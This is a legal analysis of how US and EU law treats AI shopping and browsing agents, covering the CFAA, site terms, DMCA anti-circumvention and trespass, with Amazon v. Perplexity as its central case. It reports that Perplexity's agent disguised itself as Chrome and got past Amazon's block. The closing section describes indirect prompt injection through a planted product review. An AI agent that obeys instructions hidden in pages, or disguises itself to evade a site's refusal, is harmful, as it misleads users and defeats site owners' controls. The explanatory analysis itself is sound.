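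### Public pages, passwords and withdrawn permission

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant hadn't violated the CFAA by searching a licence-plate database in return for money. His department's policy forbade such searches, but his login allowed them. The Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. Under this test, a court asks whether a person may enter a system, or a part of it, regardless of their purpose. The Court warned that if breaking a computer-use policy were enough to violate the CFAA, the act would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". It left open whether a gate has to be a technical barrier or can also be a term in a contract or policy.

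The Ninth Circuit applied this idea to public web pages in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). The analytics company hiQ kept collecting public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop and set up technical blocks. The court reasoned that a page open to everyone has no gate, so access to it probably can't be "without authorization". The case concerned a preliminary injunction, and the judges had to find only that hiQ had raised a serious question. On this reasoning, a fetcher that loads the public stroller comparison after the site has refused it probably doesn't violate the CFAA.

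Accounts are different because the user's permission may not be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a rival social network called Power had entered Facebook accounts with their users' permission. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked it, but Power got around the block. The Ninth Circuit ruled that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users, and that Facebook had withdrawn its permission. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun, whom the bank can ban even if the friend agreed to the visit. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform can therefore revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their accounts with it.

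Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the Ninth Circuit quoted in *hiQ*, reads the two rulings together in Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*. On his reading, a site's restrictions matter under the CFAA only if visitors have to get past a login or something similar. Amazon's product pages are mostly public, but a customer's past orders and the checkout are behind a login.

### How Amazon and Perplexity ended up in court

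The companies had already clashed in November 2024 over a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro", which placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers could have had trouble returning what they bought. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms.

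Comet instead worked in the customer's own account. Amazon noticed it in August 2025, when Comet's user-agent string was that of Google Chrome, and asked Perplexity to identify the agent openly. Amazon says a Perplexity executive denied that Comet was "agentic". PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports the complaint's version of what followed. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent the formal letter on October 31 and sued on November 4. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying" and called its demands a threat to user choice.

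This history closely resembled that of *Power Ventures*. In both cases, users had agreed, the platform had objected, and a block had failed. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California followed that case and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the lawsuit is decided. Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA and a similar California law. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from customers' accounts. According to the legal-technology company HaystackID, it also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected.

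The Ninth Circuit paused the order on March 17, the day it was due to take effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). Three of its judges heard the appeal in June, and one worried about the "unintended consequences" of approving the injunction under a law written decades before AI agents existed (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

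### Why the court decided that the user "accessed" Amazon

Comet's requests to Amazon come from the user's own computer. When the parent asks for a stroller, the assistant sends screenshots of Amazon's pages to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as to click on a product. Those servers choose each step, but they don't communicate with Amazon.

That routing decided the appeal. In a unanimous opinion by Judge Milan Smith, the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and found that Perplexity "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers". Amazon argued that Perplexity entered through the assistant, which Perplexity's servers direct. The judges disagreed because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. They considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced", that the user uses to enter Amazon's system.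 Perplexity had compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout, though no one would think that Apple had accessed the store's system.

The court said *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter because the judges in 2016 had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused mostly on authorization. Cooley adds that Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. According to Ropes & Gray, the court also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which involved a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. A judge had declined to treat this as access by the extension's maker. Comet's assistant does much more than that extension, but its maker's servers also had no direct contact with the platform's servers.

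Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so any doubt about the CFAA's wording counted against Amazon. The CFAA's words mean the same in civil and criminal cases, so prosecutors could also use a broad reading adopted for Amazon. The judges worried that prosecutors could then charge Comet's users with conspiracy or with aiding Perplexity's unauthorized access. Amazon's claim under California's law, which defines access more broadly, failed for the same reason as its federal claim.

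The ruling is clearer about network connections than about responsibility. Perplexity's servers may choose every click while the parent cooks dinner, so it is a little odd to say that only the parent has entered the shop. A direct connection to the site can't be the whole test. If a criminal secretly takes control of a stranger's computer and uses it to get into a bank account, the criminal has no direct connection to the bank but is still the intruder, and the stranger is not. Comet differs because its user chose the tool and asked for the task. The court seems to have recognised the problem, since it left open whether an operator could control an agent so closely that the operator itself gains entry.

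### Amazon's evidence of harm

To keep its injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would probably suffer harm that money couldn't repair. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, and that the assistant put customers' data at risk. The judges found the first argument abstract. The second didn't convince them, partly because Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce the claimed security risks. They concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

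This finding was about Amazon's evidence and doesn't show that Comet is safe. Amazon's letter had cited published reports of security flaws in Comet, including some that let a web page misdirect the assistant. An expert might fail to reproduce a flaw fully because Perplexity had fixed it or the original report had overstated it, but also because the test wasn't very good.

### Should a site be able to refuse its customer's agent?

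Amazon's public position is that agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part. A spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should deal openly with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which should do the same with airlines.

The security argument for this is better than the court's treatment of the evidence might suggest. If a malicious page misdirects an agent inside a customer's account, Amazon sees an order from a known customer with a valid login. Knowing that an agent placed it would let Amazon apply extra checks, or suspend one product after a flaw comes to light. Kaba adds that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment details and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. (Perplexity has said that customers' credentials stay on their own devices.)

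Amazon has commercial reasons for wanting control, too. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026) points out that retailers also make money from ads, product placement and persuading people to buy more, all of which an agent may skip. Amazon's own practice weakens its appeal to openness. Wu notes that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites, and cites a report that some brands were upset to find their products included without permission.

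Perplexity's supporters emphasise that people are entitled to choose their own software. EFF, Firefox maker Mozilla and other allies filed a brief that treats Comet as a browser that its users operate. The judges remarked that this brief described the system most clearly. If a letter from Amazon could make Comet's developer a hacker, other sites could presumably send the same letter to the makers of ad blockers, password managers or screen readers. EFF says the CFAA often comes up when it advises developers, even those who only build tools that other people use to visit websites.

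The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, objected to Amazon's interpretation of the law in ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They argued that it would discourage public-interest journalism and research, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Researchers who study what platforms show people sometimes ask volunteers to install software that records it. In 2020, Facebook demanded that a New York University team stop using a browser extension through which volunteers shared the political ads they saw. Under Amazon's theory, researchers who ignored such a demand could face a claim under a criminal statute.

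Amazon's security argument supports a duty to disclose that an agent is being used. The CFAA is a poor way to impose that duty, because a site could use the law against any tool for any reason, including that the tool helps customers compare prices. The judges didn't decide whether Comet should have identified itself, because the question no longer mattered once they found that Perplexity wasn't the one entering the site.

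### Which agents remain exposed

The court limited its decision to "access" under the CFAA and to the assistant's interactions with Amazon on the evidence it had. It wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It did not rule out other claims against Perplexity, and a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges did not need to decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000.

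The table applies the court's reasoning to the three ways of running an agent, assuming the site has told the operator to stay away. Only the bottom row describes facts like those in the Amazon case.

| Arrangement | Reading public pages | Entering the user's account |
|---|---|---|
| Fetcher on the operator's servers | The operator contacts the site, but under *hiQ* probably needs no authorization | Rarely arises, because fetchers normally have no login |
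| Browser on the operator's servers | As for a fetcher | The operator contacts the site directly, so *Power Ventures* may apply |
| Browser on the user's computer, steered by a remote model | The user contacts the site | The user is the one who enters, unless the operator has much more control than Perplexity was shown to have |

Operators that run browsers on their own servers and let users sign in to their accounts face the greatest risk. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers advise operators not to connect their own computers directly to the sites that their agents visit. Google-Agent and ChatGPT's agent both make such connections.

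Liability isn't certain even then. A company that rents out remote desktops sends requests from its own machines, but it doesn't obviously enter every site its customers visit. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman comments on the ruling and recalls a copyright case about a cable company that stored recordings on its own equipment for subscribers. The court decided that the subscribers made the copies, because they had pressed the button. A court could similarly decide that the parent, not OpenAI, enters Amazon, even though the browser runs in OpenAI's data centre.

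It's hard to say how much more control a company would need over a local browser's assistant to change the result, since Perplexity's servers already choose the assistant's steps. The result could plausibly change if an agent began tasks nobody had requested, or used a shopping trip to collect prices for its operator.

Under the ruling, an agent that runs on the user's computer has much better protection under the CFAA than one that uses a browser on the operator's servers, but sites can recognise the server-based browser much more easily. An operator that identifies its agent and leaves when told to has little to fear, but one that plans to continue after a refusal now has a legal reason to run the agent on its users' computers, where it is harder to detect.

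### Does an agent inherit its user's permission?

The court resolved the case by deciding who had entered the site, so it did not decide whether a user's permission covers the company behind an agent. If that company does count as the one entering, a platform's refusal overrides the user's consent under *Power Ventures*, which is still the law in the Ninth Circuit.

Kerr prefers a test from agency law, under which a person may use someone else's password when, and only when, acting on that person's behalf. He once gave his assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect his students' assignments, and for legal purposes, he writes, "she was me". He contrasts her with a man called Rich, who paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for a password and used it for his own profit. By this test, Perplexity would be authorized while buying the stroller for the parent,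 but not if it used the parent's login to study Amazon's prices for itself.

Wu turns a similar idea into a presumption. Courts would assume that an operator carrying out a user's task has the user's permission, wherever the operator's computers are, unless the site shows that the operator used the session for its own purposes. Wu finds support in *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 case about a support company that used automated tools to download files for Oracle's licensees. Oracle's terms prohibited the tools, but the licensees were entitled to the files, and the Ninth Circuit found no violation of California's computer-access law.

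A test based on what the user asked the agent to do avoids the strange result that an operator's liability depends on which machine runs the browser, but it is harder for a site to apply. Amazon can see what an agent requested but not what the user asked for, so it may be unable to tell whether the agent went beyond the user's instructions. Wu replies that sites can examine the requests and get the user's instructions as evidence in a lawsuit. That might work for Amazon, but a small shop could hardly afford to sue to find out.

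Amazon identified a difficult case for this approach when it asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. A user might tell Comet only to "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system might then choose Amazon, use the customer's saved login and click through to the order. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon as saying that "the user never chose to visit the Amazon store". The argument for exempting fetchers from robots.txt has the same weakness when the agent picks the page. Still, a customer who has saved an Amazon login in a shopping agent has reason to expect it to shop there. Under an agency test, choosing the shop would probably count as part of the errand, as it would for a human assistant sent to buy paper towels.

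Kerr also asks whether a shop's login is the kind of gate at issue in the earlier cases. In *Power Ventures* the password protected private messages, whereas many shops require an account mainly to track customers and target ads. Amazon's accounts seem to do both. A customer's address and order history are private, but it would be odd for the law to treat viewing a public product page more seriously because the customer was signed in.

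### What has happened since the ruling

In August, Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 Ninth Circuit judges. Besides giving the paper-towel example, it argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard to Judge Chesney's decision, according to *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026). The court refused on September 10, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026), and the lawsuit continued in Judge Chesney's court.

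On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's, contrary to what Perplexity had told the judges. If Amazon can prove that contact, it will have disproved the factual claim that decided the appeal. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on early evidence, so Judge Chesney could reach a different conclusion on a fuller record.

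Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and that Meta had declined. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon then saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to.

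Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it keeps them in secure storage where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Amazon is concerned with who holds the passwords and Meta is describing what the model can read. The legal position would depend on where the browser runs. If Meta's servers sign in to Amazon with stored passwords, Muse is more exposed under the CFAA than Comet was.

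### Unauthorized access in the UK and the EU

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows to be unauthorized. This wording might suit Amazon better than the CFAA's, because Perplexity's servers arguably cause the customer's computer to act even if they never contact Amazon's. But a British court would have to decide whether the customer's consent was enough, and the act gives a shop no right to sue for damages. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right" when the intruder infringes a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Its preamble says that breaking terms of service alone shouldn't lead to criminal liability. An agent using its customer's valid password would therefore have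 a good defence in the EU, though a weaker one if a court regarded a block like Amazon's as a security measure, and member states can adopt stricter rules.

### Could the user be liable?

If the customer is the one who enters Amazon, the customer might seem to bear the legal risk. HaystackID reports that Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt expects frustrated platforms to send users demand letters and sue them, much as record companies once sued their own customers.

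A CFAA claim against an ordinary customer looks weak. The parent has a valid account and is allowed to see everything in it, so Amazon is objecting to the software the parent used. Under *Van Buren*, breaking a rule about how to use a system one may enter is probably not a violation, though some doubt remains because the Supreme Court did not decide whether contract terms can limit access. One customer is also unlikely to cause $5,000 of loss. The claim would be stronger if Amazon closed the account and the parent sent an agent back in through someone else's account.

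Users of agents that run on an operator's servers may face a different risk. If a court found that the operator had entered a site without authorization, someone might accuse the user of directing the entry. In the Ryanair case, the judge accepted that a company could be liable under the CFAA for directing or inducing another party's unauthorized access. Schwarz thinks this reasoning could apply to a person who directs an AI agent. But Booking.com was a large business that obtained tickets through another company, and applying the same theory to a parent buying a stroller would be a considerable step.

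A user who ended up in court might struggle to show what instructions the agent had. HaystackID points out that part of the record of prompts, pages and clicks may be on the operator's servers, and that the operator may delete it on its own schedule. If the operator isn't a party to the case, the user may need a subpoena to get that part.

Amazon has a simpler remedy, which is to suspend or close customers' accounts. Schwarz writes that Amazon suspended some accounts early in the dispute and then reversed course, while Wu finds nothing in the record to suggest that it terminated the account of anyone using Comet's assistant. Amazon may have sued Perplexity instead because punishing its own customers would be unpopular. But its conditions of use cover customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", and the notice to Muse's users relied on them.

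## Do terms of use and copyright law give sites another way to refuse agents?

A breach of contract claim is an attractive option for a site that has lost on computer access. Amazon's conditions of use restrict agents, and customers accept those conditions when they open an account, so Amazon wouldn't have to prove who entered its servers. A week after Perplexity's win in the Ninth Circuit, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, advised retailers to explicitly ban automated agents in their terms and to get customers' consent conspicuously. Consent matters because terms generally bind only people who have agreed to them.

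### How a visitor comes to agree

American courts ask whether the visitor had notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement. A shopper who ticks a box beside "I agree to the terms" has usually agreed, even without reading them. Terms that sit behind a link at the foot of the page and claim to bind anyone who browses usually don't bind an ordinary visitor. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce such terms against a customer, although the link was on every page of the site.

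Many sites do something in between, such as placing a line near the sign-up button that says continuing means agreeing to the terms. Judges then look closely at the text's size, colour and position. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit decided that a fitness company's sign-up screens did not bind the user to its terms.

A site's terms can sometimes bind a visitor who knows about them but never clicked to accept them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio queried Register.com's database every day and received the terms with each answer. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand each day after seeing the sign with the price. A publisher that sends its terms to an operator, and then records more visits from the operator's fetcher, could make a similar argument, though it would be much weaker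 for the first visit.

### Who agrees when an agent clicks?

Lawmakers addressed automated contracts long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a record without a person reviewing it. Under the act, such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or saw the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made through electronic agents, provided the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". So the parent normally can't get out of a stroller order just because software clicked "buy".

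The model law was written for systems that follow fixed rules. Its official comments treat the program as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. The comments also anticipate AI programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to adapt the definition.

Neither statute settles whose tool a shopping agent is. The parent asked for the stroller, but OpenAI built the agent and may run its browser. For the purchase, the agent is most naturally treated as the parent's tool, since the parent pays and gets the stroller. The question is harder for other terms the agent accepts along the way. For example, it may have to dismiss a pop-up containing an arbitration clause before it can see a price, but the parent authorized a purchase and never thought about giving up the right to sue. If courts borrowed from the law of human agents, they would ask whether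 accepting such terms was a normal part of the errand, or whether the parent had led the shop to believe it was. The answer is probably yes for terms accepted at checkout, but less clear for terms accepted at a shop the agent looked at and rejected.

The usual test of notice also fits agents badly, because it depends on what a reasonable person would see on the screen. A language model can process small grey print as easily as a headline, and a fetcher that strips a page to text loses the layout. A court could decide that the agent had better notice than any human customer, or that there was no notice because no person saw the terms. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades between computer programs, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That approach helps little with a language model, because its developers never considered the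 particular shop's terms.

A recent American court order bears on the question, though it concerns crawling for training. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its forums to train Claude. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson of the federal court in northern California wrote that the two companies "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement". But Rijo explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026) that she was deciding only which court should hear the case, and that her statement rests on untested allegations. Anthropic's lawyer called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain" and agreed with the judge that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping. On that reading, a fetcher that loads one thread to answer one question might not breach the agreement.

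### Three scraping cases

hiQ lost *hiQ v. LinkedIn* on contract, though many people remember the case as a victory for scraping. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement as a customer. In November 2022, Judge Edward Chen found that it had breached the agreement by scraping profiles and by having contractors use fake accounts. The next month hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop. A contract can therefore forbid a visitor to scrape a page even if the page is open to that visitor under the CFAA.

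Chen reached a different result in *Meta v. Bright Data* in January 2024. Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools, had held Facebook and Instagram accounts and had accepted Meta's terms. But Chen read those terms as governing what people do as users of the services, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had collected data while logged in. The contract did not cover visits to public pages without a login, even by a company that had once agreed to it. Meta dropped the rest of its case the following month. The ruling depended on Meta's wording, so another site could write broader terms. It would still have to show that the logged-out visitor had accepted them.

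In May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed X's claims in *X v. Bright Data*. X's users own the copyright in their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence. Under federal copyright law, those users decide who else may copy the posts, within limits such as fair use. Alsup concluded that X was trying to use its terms to take over that decision and charge for copying, which would create a private copyright system in conflict with the federal one. Better drafting wouldn't fix that conflict. In November 2024, he let X revive part of the case on new allegations that scraping had impaired its servers.

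Lawyers call this displacement of state law "preemption", and courts disagree about how far it goes. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law displaced a contract claim by Genius, a lyrics site, which had accused Google of displaying lyrics copied from its pages. Judge Thompson, however, found that Reddit's claims concerned restrictions on how and why visitors may access the site, false statements by Anthropic, strain on servers and promises about users' privacy, none of which copyright protects. Her order is weaker support for sites than it appears, because a judge deciding whether to send a case back to state court must resolve any doubt in favour of doing so.

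Anthropic raised the same objection there in August. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reported that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule. Reddit's users wrote most of what is on its site, and a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* said copyright claims would be harder for Reddit to prove.

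Preemption should be less of an obstacle to a contract claim when an agent acts inside a customer's account. Using a forbidden tool to place an order has little to do with copyright, whereas a complaint that ChatGPT summarised an article is close to a complaint about copying. Contract claims are therefore strongest against customers, but a shop has good reason not to sue them.

A site can sue an agent's operator for interference with contract, claiming that the operator knowingly induced customers to break their agreements with the site. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is a useful precedent because it involved software that acted for its users. MDY sold a program that played the early levels of the online game *World of Warcraft*, whose terms prohibited bots. The Ninth Circuit held that players who used the program broke their contract but didn't infringe copyright, and it sent the interference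 claim against MDY back for trial. Eric Goldman, commenting in McCarthy's post on the Amazon ruling, recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. He wonders whether the case means that Amazon should win against Perplexity under some other law.

### Is robots.txt a lock?

Blizzard had more success with Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law aimed at people who break the copy protection on films and software. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if it ordinarily requires people to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing means avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure without that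 authority. The section also covers suppliers of circumvention tools. The Ninth Circuit held MDY liable for selling a program that evaded Blizzard's bot-detection software.

Sites now plead Section 1201 against scrapers because it avoids several of the problems with other claims. It applies even if the visitor never agreed to any terms. Preemption isn't an obstacle, because the section is part of federal copyright law. It may also protect pages that anyone can read, which the CFAA probably doesn't after *hiQ*. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that SerpApi, which Google has sued for scraping its search results, multiplied the minimum by Google's count of the acts and got $7.06 trillion. A court seems very unlikely to award that much, but a much smaller award could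 ruin a start-up.

The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, tried to apply the section to robots.txt. It alleged that OpenAI's GPTBot had scraped its sites for training although their robots.txt files disallowed it. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. A crawler can load a disallowed page without supplying anything or going through any process. Stein added that even if the file were an access control, disregarding an instruction is not circumvention, which requires an act that disables the measure, much like breaking in.

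Ziff Davis relied on a 2007 case in which a court treated robots.txt as a technological measure. But in that case the file did stop people from seeing archived pages, because it caused the Wayback Machine to withhold them. Stein also refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt. OpenAI hadn't asked Stein to dismiss Ziff Davis's ordinary infringement claims over training and ChatGPT's answers.

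A robots.txt rule can still matter as evidence. Operators sometimes argue that anyone who publishes on the open web gives implied permission for routine copying. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a court accepted this argument against an author who knew how to tell Google not to keep copies of his pages and chose not to. An operator would have more difficulty claiming implied permission from a site that had disallowed its fetcher by name. The absence of a rule doesn't necessarily give permission either, as a New York court held in 2013 in a case between the Associated Press and the news-monitoring company Meltwater. (In the EU, the file can also reserve rights against text and data mining.)

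### Two judges on one anti-bot system

Anti-bot challenges are a better candidate for Section 1201 than robots.txt, because a program has to get past them. Two courts have considered SearchGuard, which Google introduced in January 2025 to keep automated visitors out of its search results. SerpApi disguises automated searches as ordinary people's and sells the results to customers including Perplexity. Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity in October 2025, because Google's results contain extracts from Reddit posts. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleged that Perplexity's citations to Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025.

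Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let most of Reddit's Section 1201 case proceed in July 2026. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that a measure can't control access to something people can see freely. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that he answered by comparing SearchGuard to facial recognition that opens a house's door for residents but not for other visitors. He found that extracts of several sentences could be creative enough for copyright, and that someone who doesn't own the copyright can sue if circumvention has injured them. Perplexity could be liable as well as SerpApi, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity had set the parameters and run the queries itself.

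Judge Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's state claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because he found that copyright law displaced them. Four months earlier, Judge Thompson had let the same types of claims by Reddit survive against Anthropic. The facts differ, but the two orders aren't easy to reconcile.

Google has done worse with its own system, SearchGuard. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California agreed that faking a browser's identity and solving visual puzzles by machine can be circumvention. But in July 2026 she permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary search results, because SearchGuard wasn't protecting a copyrighted work there. On November 9 she also dismissed a narrower claim about material Google licenses from others, such as images in its information boxes, because Google hadn't shown that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard. She gave Google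 until November 30 to try again. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that she did not rule that the scraping was lawful.

The two judges seem to disagree about Reddit's licence with Google. Engelmayer thought it plausible that Reddit had authorized SearchGuard through the licence and its agreement with users. He distinguished Gonzalez Rogers's July ruling because Google had said little then about what its licences required. Google supplied terms from the Reddit licence in August, but Gonzalez Rogers found them inadequate in November. Both judges were assessing complaints, so the plaintiffs have not yet had to prove their allegations.

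A publisher protecting its own articles would avoid most of Google's difficulties, because it owns the copyright and chose the barrier. If the stroller review site puts an anti-bot challenge in front of its comparison, and an operator disguises its fetcher to get past it, the site may have a better claim than Google did. A shop is in a weaker position because prices are facts, which can't be copyrighted, though the shop's photos and descriptions may be protected. An agent that identifies itself and leaves when the server refuses it hasn't circumvented anything.

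Courts also disagree about whether the circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit said in *MDY* that no connection is necessary, but another federal appeals court has required one. Engelmayer didn't choose between them, because he found a connection in Reddit's case. The answer could decide a case about an agent that reads a page, reports the price and discards the text, because that use may well be lawful. If no connection is necessary, a site could use an anti-bot challenge to turn almost any objection to agents, including one to price comparison, into a federal claim.

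With agents like Comet, it is also harder to say who did the circumventing. The user's own browser loads the page, and the user may have completed the challenge themselves. Engelmayer treated Perplexity as a circumventor because it ran the queries itself, and that reasoning doesn't clearly apply to these agents.

### Damage to a server

Trespass to chattels is an old tort that protects movable property from interference, and site owners have applied it to servers since the 1990s. The owner has to show that someone intentionally interfered with the server without permission and caused harm. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered an auction-comparison site to stop sending eBay roughly 100,000 automated requests a day. The requests were only about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but the judge reasoned that other companies would do the same if he allowed them.

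California's Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), where a former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The court required damage to the system or some impairment of how it functions, and Intel lost because its computers had kept working normally. Annoyance at what a visitor does with the information isn't enough. X's original trespass claim against Bright Data failed for lack of such damage or impairment, which is why its later allegations about impaired servers mattered.

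Reddit's trespass claim against Anthropic will test how much strain on a server a court requires. Reddit alleges about 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in total, while more than 100 million people use the site each day. A small site that many fetchers visit at once could more easily prove that its server slowed down, but it would have to show how much each operator contributed.

One agent opening one page does no measurable harm. If an operator's agents fetch pages from its own servers, their visits might together count as measurable harm. If the agents run in browsers on users' own computers, a court might treat the visits as separate acts by thousands of customers. Goldman sees no easy answer, because sites need legal protection against hostile attacks but will claim more control than they need.

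### One page, a paywall and an account

The table sets out what the three claims could give a site under US law.

| Claim | One public page | A page behind a paywall | A customer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Weak, because a logged-out visitor has usually agreed to nothing | Good against a subscriber whose terms ban agents | Strongest against the customer; the site may reach the operator through interference with contract |
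| Circumvention (Section 1201) | None for ignoring robots.txt; possible if the agent gets past an anti-bot challenge | Strong if the agent defeats the paywall; doubtful if it uses the subscriber's login | Doubtful if the agent uses the customer's login |
| Trespass to chattels | Almost nothing from one visit | Almost nothing from one visit | Almost nothing, unless agents' traffic impairs the server |

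Section 1201 may not apply when an agent logs in with a password. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York court held that entering with someone else's valid password isn't circumvention, since the access control works as designed, though some later courts have disagreed. A subscriber's own agent has a better argument than the intruder in that case, because the subscriber has paid to read the page.

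That leaves the publisher with its subscription terms. It would lose almost nothing if a subscriber's agent read one article, and a lawsuit would cost far more than the subscription, so a ban on agents is mainly useful as grounds for cancelling the account.

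## How can a web page give orders to the agent that reads it?

Suppose a stranger posts a review on the stroller's product page that tells AI agents to recommend another brand. This is an indirect prompt injection, and it can determine what the agent recommends even though the shop didn't write it and the parent may never see it.

### One stream of text

The operator's standing instructions, the parent's request and the stranger's review all reach the model in a single stream of text. Operators can mark where the page begins and ends and train the model to give priority to the user's words. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions on the page, but they don't guarantee that it will treat the review only as information.

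Database software can offer such a guarantee. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the visitor's text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. They only predict the next piece of text from everything so far, so there may never be a complete fix. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) likewise writes that prompt injection isn't a problem one can solve and move on from.

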